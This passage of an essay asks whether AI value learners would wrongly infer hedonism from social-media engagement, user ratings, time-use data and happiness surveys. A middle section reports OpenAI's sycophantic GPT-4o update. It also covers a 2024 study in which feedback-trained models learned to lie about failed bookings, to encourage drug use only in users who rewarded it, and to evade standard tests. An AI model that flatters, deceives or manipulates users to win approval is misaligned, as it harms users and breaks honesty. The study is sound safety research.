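But ranking posts this way serves users only if engaging with a post shows that they want to see it, which is the revealed-preference assumption. Feeds therefore show where that assumption leads on a very large scale, though not what a learner with a good model of human error would conclude. They are also an imperfect test of the assumption, because companies earn money from attention and don't rank by engagement alone. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that most large platforms give some weight to measures of a post's quality.

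### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that aims only to make its users happy, not to profit, but can observe only how long they stay.

Like Peysakhovich's dieter, the user in their model has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2. Each post is worth v on average to system 2 while she is interested, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each post, she remains interested with probability q. With probability p, a post also hooks system 1, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness" and compare it to the pull of one more potato chip.

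She stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can't until a post fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this, so she opens the app only if she expects to gain from it overall. With W at 1, v at 2 and q at 0.8, making the posts more moreish has these effects:

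| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | Average session, in posts | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

If a platform gradually raised p, her sessions would double in length while their value to her fell to zero. Her sessions would be longest just before she quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among its heaviest users.

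Better posts lengthen sessions too. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9, she also reads 10 posts on average, but her net utility is 10. More detailed records of session length would not always reveal the difference, because p and q affect it in the same way. A feed with q at 0.8 and p at 0.5 and a feed with those two numbers swapped both produce sessions of 6 posts on average, with the same mix of long and short ones. If v is 4, the first feed is worth 14 to her and the second is worth 2.

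Posts that hook system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2, so a gripping post isn't necessarily bad for her. If v = 2 + p, her net utility in the original example rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p approaches 0.55, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9.

The platform needs other data to tell these cases apart. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay, since the user in the table's third row, for example, wanted to read 5 posts but read 8. It could also check whether users with longer sessions visit less often, since system 2 decides whether to open the app. Or it could interrupt the feed with a suggested break. If many users leave at the break, that suggests p is high, because users who are still interested will carry on and the break gives those who are merely hooked a chance to leave.

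These tests all depend on assumptions about what a break or a survey answer means. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, as Peysakhovich did with his dieter.

Autoplay has the opposite effect to a break, because it starts the next video before system 2 regains control. Courts have begun to consider such design choices. In March 2026, a California jury in K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The finding concerned the companies' conduct, so it doesn't establish how much of anyone's scrolling is unwanted.

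### Angrier tweets that people didn't ask for

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranker selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

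The ranker's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness and anxiety, by about half as much. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranker's tweets also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and happier, by 0.12.

Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranker would make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankers bring people back, and people presumably come back to what makes them feel good. A hedonist would predict much the same. Happiness did rise, but anger also rose, by more than twice as much.

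Users didn't seem to enjoy being angry. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the ranker's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones, though they rated its tweets as a whole 0.06 higher. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they enjoy outrage, but that wouldn't explain why the tweets also made them feel more anxious.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user had said they most wanted. It made readers happier and less angry than the ranker's feed did. In this case, a learner that inferred values from what people said would have given happiness more weight than one that inferred them from behavior. This counts against the view that moving from behavior to stated preference leads away from pleasure. However, the third feed was less hostile mainly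 because it left out tweets from the other political side, and people might not endorse that omission if they thought about it. The feed was also drawn from only about twenty tweets, so it may differ from what a platform could build.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a starker conflict between what young adults said they wanted and what engaged them. The news feeds that participants arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. A learner that ranked stories to maximize engagement would therefore have matched these participants' stated preferences less closely than one that ordered stories at random.

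### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

People can also choose an app sensibly and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues offered more than 1,000 American college students choices about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. Active users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok by themselves, and $47 to leave Instagram. But the average TikTok user would pay $24, and the average Instagram user $6, to have all the participating students at their university leave together.

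These answers imply how much users would dislike being the only one to leave. If a TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody used it, and would be another $55 worse off if she left alone, then staying off while everyone else is on costs her $79:

| Average for active users over four weeks, compared with nobody using the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Using it while others do | −$24 | −$6 |
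| Staying off while others use it | −$79 | −$53 |

If a student turns down $50 to leave TikTok, a value learner could correctly infer that she prefers using it to being left out, but it would be wrong to infer that she is glad to have TikTok. An assistant that made this mistake and had influence over a whole campus might then promote the app to everyone.

Bursztyn and colleagues point out that even fully rational people can be caught in this trap, whereas the overuse that Allcott and colleagues measured in their phone-limit experiment involved failures of self-control. Correcting for present bias or cues therefore wouldn't fix the learner's mistake. The learner needs to compare using the app with a world in which others don't use it either, and no individual's everyday choices include that option.

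Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, also asked users who wanted an app gone why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason, ahead of entertainment, and was named by 40 percent of these TikTok users and 76 percent of these Instagram users. Even if a hedonist counts scrolling out of fear as avoiding pain, an assistant could do more good by helping a group of friends agree to leave together than by offering more entertaining videos.

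The dollar amounts are less certain than the existence of the trap. Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have liked the apps less than other students do. The answers are also not fully consistent, since 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for a joint deactivation but only 33 percent said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Still, when the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, students placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, so the method doesn't make every product look like a trap.

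### Ranking by return visits and stated satisfaction

A platform could still rely on behavior but measure a more deliberate act, such as returning to the app the next month, which takes more of a decision than watching the next video.

Several companies have found that content that keeps people on a platform today doesn't always make them return. Cunningham and colleagues, who include current and former platform employees, describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users. Removing the measures that catch clickbait had the largest effect. The group viewed about 0.4 percent more posts after a month, but was less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison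 group.

A learner that judged the clickbait after one month would have concluded that people wanted it. Waiting longer corrected the mistake. The model of the hooked user predicts this, because in it the user's deliberate side decides whether to return. But waiting wouldn't help with the TikTok trap, because someone who fears missing out will come back every day for years.

Companies also ask users directly, with questions such as whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organized used such surveys. Since few people answer them, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4 percent of the variation. A value learner that relied on stated satisfaction would have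 little information about most people's reactions to most posts.

Ranking feeds by someone else's idea of good content instead of by engagement doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, they assigned 9,386 users to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives that favored material such as constructive posts or reliable news. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. Users' well-being didn't detectably change, and they reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so users still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

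Northwestern University (2026) describes another experiment, in which a feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to the most prolific posters. This reduced people's exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. If toxic posts had held people's attention by pleasing them, seeing fewer of these posts should have made the feed less enjoyable.

### Assistants that learned to win approval

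Chat assistants can learn from a more explicit signal, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and added a signal based on these ratings to the others that scored answers during reinforcement learning. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its stated release date.

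In its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If user ratings get 30 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, and training starts to favor flattery.

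OpenAI had tested the update on a few users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is much like judging clickbait after a month, except that people were giving an opinion rather than just scrolling. Asking for ratings therefore doesn't solve the problem for a learner if people give them while still enjoying the compliment.

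In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained much further to earn such ratings. They repeatedly trained a small language model that already had safety training to win approval from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of traveling.

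The lie earns approval because the user believes they have what they want. On Heathwood's account of pleasure, the user even takes pleasure in the booking, since they desire it and believe it exists. A learner that had inferred hedonism would treat the lie as acceptable as long as nobody found out, or as long as the pleasure outweighed the later disappointment. The user would still object, because they asked for a seat on a plane.

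In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use to an assistant acting as a therapist. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users respond well to being encouraged to give in. Even when they were just 2 percent of users, the assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It had learned which users responded well to encouragement, not that people in general want drugs or pleasure.

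Such behavior is hard to detect and remove. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, even up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice. When the researchers used another model to filter out bad conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but steered more people away from booking.

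The models also explained their behavior in a private scratchpad, where they almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. These explanations may not reflect how the models actually reached their answers, but they suggest a risk for learners that describe people's motives in ordinary words, like the one Zhao and colleagues built. If designers also trained such a learner on approval, it might come to describe people as wanting whatever had earned it good ratings.

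The experiment's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit, so the results don't show how many real users would reward bad advice, but they do show that a small minority could be enough to teach a model to give it. OpenAI's experience makes the basic mechanism more credible, though the behavior of its updated model was far milder than the behavior in the simulations.

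### Whether these systems learned that people want pleasure

If a feed ranker had learned that people want pleasure, it should have ranked posts lower when they held people's attention but made them miserable. Twitter's ranker promoted angry political tweets that people said they didn't want. The simplest explanation is that it had learned which tweets get a reaction. Similarly, the assistants learned which answers get approval, including answers that didn't give people what they had asked for. Pleasure often leads to attention and approval, so the systems did learn some of what people enjoy, as the small rise in happiness on Twitter suggests.

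This judgment is based on what the systems selected or generated. A large ranker might still contain something like an estimate of how enjoyable each post is, because that would help it predict clicks, and none of these studies examined a ranker's internals to check. But such an estimate wouldn't amount to hedonism if the ranker overrode it whenever anger drew more clicks.

A value learner trained on the same records could still infer hedonism if "pleasure" were its only feature that could explain behavior driven by angry tweets, fear of missing out and autoplaying videos. Adding features for attention and social pressure would reduce this risk, as would including people's answers about which posts they had wanted to see.

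The records also mostly contain choices among posts that a ranker had already selected for their power to hold attention, and extra features won't fix this. A learner would see someone pick one gripping video over another thousands of times, but seldom see them choose between the feed and dinner with a friend. The smart pantry's large bags of Doritos created the same problem. Data from chronological feeds would be somewhat better, because their order doesn't depend on earlier clicks. But Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts the ranker has shown them, so even a chronological feed partly reflects the ranker's earlier selections.

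## Whether the rest of human choice points away from pleasure

A value learner with data on people's whole lives, not just their social media feeds and shopping, would observe them raising children, caring for sick parents and staying in jobs they don't enjoy. Compulsive behavior would be a small part of that data. But pleasure might explain much of the rest too, so the learner would need data on how people choose between an option they expect to enjoy more and one they want for other reasons.

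### How much of life is compulsive

In the United States, 44.6 million people, or 15.3 percent of those aged 12 or older, had a substance use disorder in 2025, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the national drug survey. The Addiction Policy Forum reports that about 22.5 percent of them had a severe disorder, or about 10 million people and 3.4 percent of that age group. These totals cover alcohol and other drugs but not nicotine, and 46.9 million people had used tobacco in the past month. Gambling disorder is rarer, and the World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 percent of adults worldwide have it.

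Ordinary leisure takes up far more time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over averaged 5.2 hours of leisure and sports a day in 2025, half of it watching television. They averaged 3.0 hours of work, counting weekends and people without jobs, and about 2 hours of housework, cooking and similar tasks. Since they slept for about 9 hours, leisure filled roughly a third of their waking time.

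A learner shouldn't infer values directly from these hours. People watched television for 156 minutes a day and socialized for 35. If the learner treated each of those minutes as a choice between the two, and modeled people as noisily rational with β = 1, it would infer a reward about 1.5 higher for television than for socializing. That estimate would ignore the fact that people can watch television at any hour but can see friends only when their friends are available.

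How people spend their hours is also weak evidence of their motives. Employed adults with a child under six had 3.2 hours of leisure a day, compared with 4.5 for those with no children at home. The parents may have given up pleasure for their children's sake, or they may enjoy their children more than the leisure they lost. We can't tell which from a time diary, because it doesn't record which life the parents expected to enjoy more.

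### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave 2,699 Americans hypothetical choices, such as whether to take a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep or one that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most people said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time.

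The other 17 percent don't look like careless answers, which should have produced mismatches in both directions about equally. Among Cornell students who expected the two jobs to differ in happiness, 23 percent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1 percent said the opposite. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favored the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Only 7 percent of students said that any mismatches they had made were mistakes, though 23 percent thought they would regret them.

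Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other parts of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, the other 11 factors explained 21 percent, and all 12 together explained 41 percent. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, followed by a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

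The other factors mattered more in important decisions. For the choice between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent of the students' answers conflicted. For the choice between an interesting summer internship and a boring one that would help them get a job, 38 percent did, and adding the other factors raised the explained variation from 24 to 37 percent. A learner trained mostly on small purchases would therefore overestimate how closely people follow their expected happiness.

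The 83 percent figure is also weaker evidence for hedonism than it appears, because "happiness" in these surveys is broader than pleasure. In a Denver sample, choices conflicted with answers about life satisfaction 11 percent of the time, and with answers about feeling happy during a typical week, the question closest to pleasure, 17 percent of the time. People may also not be thinking only of themselves when they answer. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, by Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, found that what people have in mind differs from what researchers assume, including on whether the answer takes other people's interests into account.

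### Choosing a hospital

Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin (2014) and the same three colleagues studied a choice that was real and important. Graduating medical students in the United States rank the hospital training programs they would like to join, and an algorithm matches them to places in a way that gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences. The researchers surveyed 561 students shortly after they submitted their rankings. The students rated their top four programs on expected happiness and on nine features, such as prestige and social life.

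A hedonist would expect some students to accept a few unhappy years of training for a happier career. The researchers therefore also asked how happy each of the top three programs would make the students in their first ten years of work, in the rest of their careers and in retirement. They combined these answers with happiness during training, using whatever weights best predicted the students' choices. The table gives the importance of four features relative to the average feature, which counts as 1:

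| Feature | In the actual ranking | In expected happiness during training | In expected happiness over the rest of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Suits the student's partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Later happiness accounts for some of the weight students gave to career prospects, but very little of the weight they gave to prestige or a partner's needs. They seem to have wanted these partly for reasons other than their own happiness. The real gap between their rankings and their happiness ratings may be larger, since students who had just reported a ranking may have adjusted their ratings to match it. It may also be smaller, since it is hard to predict how one will feel in retirement and the long-term ratings were often tied.

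### Evidence that people do put happiness first

In *Do People Seek to Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being?*, Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2015) reached a conclusion much more favorable to hedonism. They asked 2,632 Americans to rate their well-being and then to think of changes they could make now to raise that rating. About 40 percent could think of easy changes. But only 10 to 15 percent of the sample decided against such changes because they had more important goals, which suggests that close to 90 percent were trying to get the highest rating they could.

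Fleurbaey and Schwandt treat that figure as an upper limit. Someone who can't think of an improvement may lack imagination, or may be pursuing another goal that happens to lead to the same life. The people who did hold back mostly mentioned their own future, a reason compatible with hedonism, or their families, which is harder to reconcile with it. Life satisfaction again came closer than recent emotions to what people said they were pursuing.

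Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, asked about 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between lives that offered either happiness or some other good. In one pair, for example, they either felt satisfied but didn't have enough money to get by, or had enough money but didn't feel satisfied. People clearly preferred happiness to income, children, career and education, but about three in five chose health over happiness, according to the LSE Business Review's *Would you choose to be happy?*. People in the survey also cared more about feeling good than about being satisfied with life.

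Together, these studies support a large weight on pleasure or something close to it, but inferring hedonism also requires setting the other weights near zero, which the studies don't support.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. Once connected, they would believe it was all real. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. If he was right, people want something besides pleasure.

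Dan Weijers tested this in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), and 84 percent of the students he asked did refuse. But Felipe De Brigard had already turned the question around in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He told students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave:

| What the students learned about their real life | Share who would stay in the machine |
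|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If a wish for contact with reality explained the usual refusals, far more students would have wanted to leave, especially for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people largely prefer the life they already have. Weijers tried to remove the influence of that preference by asking what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in such a machine, and answers split almost evenly. Answers also depended on the device in *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), where Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 percent of people would use the machine but 53 percent would take a pill with a similar effect.

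Familiarity may also affect surveys about more ordinary lives. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 4,000 people in which happier people were more likely to choose happy lives and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones.

A learner given only the answers to Nozick's version would be far too confident that people reject a life of pleasant illusion, while one given only the answers to De Brigard's prison version would be far too confident that they accept it. Even so, a sizable share of people choose reality in every version. This counts against the claim that pleasure governs all behavior, and less strongly against the claim that pleasure is the main thing people want. But these people may have doubted that the machine would work, even if they were told to assume it would.

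### Redescribing the sacrifice

A determined hedonist can explain the refusals too. Perhaps the thought of being connected is so unpleasant that people refuse in order to escape that discomfort. The hedonist can explain any sacrifice this way, by saying that the medical student who moves for her partner wants to avoid guilt, or that the soldier who dies for his friends couldn't have borne to survive them.

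Joseph Butler replied that this gets the order wrong. People enjoy getting something because they already wanted it. Someone who didn't care whether their friends lived would feel no relief at saving them. In his essay *Psychological Egoism*, Joel Feinberg makes the same point with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to save some piglets from drowning and then said he had acted selfishly, since he would have had no peace of mind otherwise. Feinberg asks why the piglets' deaths would have disturbed Lincoln unless he cared about them. He adds that getting satisfaction from an act doesn't make satisfaction its aim, just as an ocean liner burns coal on every trip but doesn't make the trip to burn coal.

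In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson say Butler's argument falls short. They accept that pleasure in food may depend on wanting food, but point out that a person might want food only because eating has been pleasant. Similarly, Lincoln might have cared about piglets because he had learned that their suffering upset him. They conclude that observed behavior does not settle whether people have any basic desires for the good of others.

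One argument that people want more than pleasure comes from evolution. Suppose a parent notices 95 percent of the time when her child is in danger. If she wants the child to be safe for the child's own sake, she helps whenever she notices. If she wants only to relieve her own distress, she must also become distressed, and if that happens 90 percent of the times she notices, she helps in only about 86 percent of cases. Natural selection would tend to favor the more reliable parent, and a parent with both motives would be more reliable still. The argument makes direct concern for children plausible but doesn't prove it, since selection could also have made the distress almost certain.

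### What a flexible pleasure term can explain

For a value learner, the hedonist's freedom to redescribe any choice becomes a statistical problem. Suppose 100 students each choose between two programs that differ only in prestige and that they expect to make them equally happy. Sixty-two choose the more prestigious one. Three theories give this result different probabilities:

| Theory | What it predicts | Probability of exactly 62 |
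|---|---|---|
| Students follow the happiness they report expecting | An even split | 0.4% |
| Students follow some pleasure, which could be anything | Every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely | 1.0% |
| Students value prestige as much as earlier students did | About 62 | 8.2% |

The second theory would have fit 38 or 95 just as well as 62, so the result is little evidence for it. Once the learner has seen the result, it can set "the pleasure of prestige" to about 0.5 and predict the next hundred students as well as the third theory does, but "pleasure" then means only whatever people choose. This differs from a designer leaving features off the list, because here the learner has prestige on its list and still attributes the choice to pleasure.

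Labeling a motive as pleasure would also affect how the learner acted. If it believed that a student wanted only the pleasure of prestige, it could conclude that convincing her that her program was famous was as good as getting her into a famous one. To avoid this, the designer should define pleasure before the learner sees the choices, for instance by using people's predictions of how much they will enjoy something and their ratings while they experience it. Evidence could then count against hedonism, as it does when people pursue a drug they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy.

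### Choices whose outcome the person never feels

The most informative choices are those in which the person will never learn or feel what happens. One scenario from Benjamin and colleagues comes close. An artist chooses between two painting styles that they enjoy equally. One pays $40,000 a year and brings fame only after death, and the other pays $60,000 and leaves no memorable impact.

About half of the Cornell students chose the fame. But among those who expected a difference in happiness, 61 percent thought the fame would make them happier, presumably because the artist could look forward to being famous. Only 8 percent chose fame while expecting to be happier with the money. Wills and life insurance have the same weakness as evidence, because people can enjoy knowing that they have provided for their families.

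An assistant could test this more cleanly by asking for instructions in advance. Suppose a father has life insurance to protect his daughter, and the assistant asks what it should do if it discovers that the policy is void. It could replace the policy without telling him and take the cost out of his vacation budget, or it could do nothing. Either way he will still believe that his daughter is protected, but he will have better vacations if the assistant does nothing. A man who wanted only his own pleasure would therefore tell it to do nothing.

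Most fathers would presumably tell the assistant to replace the policy. A hedonist can answer that a father would feel guilty telling it not to. The assistant could test this by raising the price. If he would pay $2,000 a year for twenty years to avoid a minute's guilt over a question he will soon forget, he is not trying to get the most pleasure out of his life. At most, his feelings at the moment of choosing decide what he does. An assistant that accepted this form of hedonism would still have no reason to keep quiet about the policy, because he has told it to protect his daughter at the expense of his own later pleasure.
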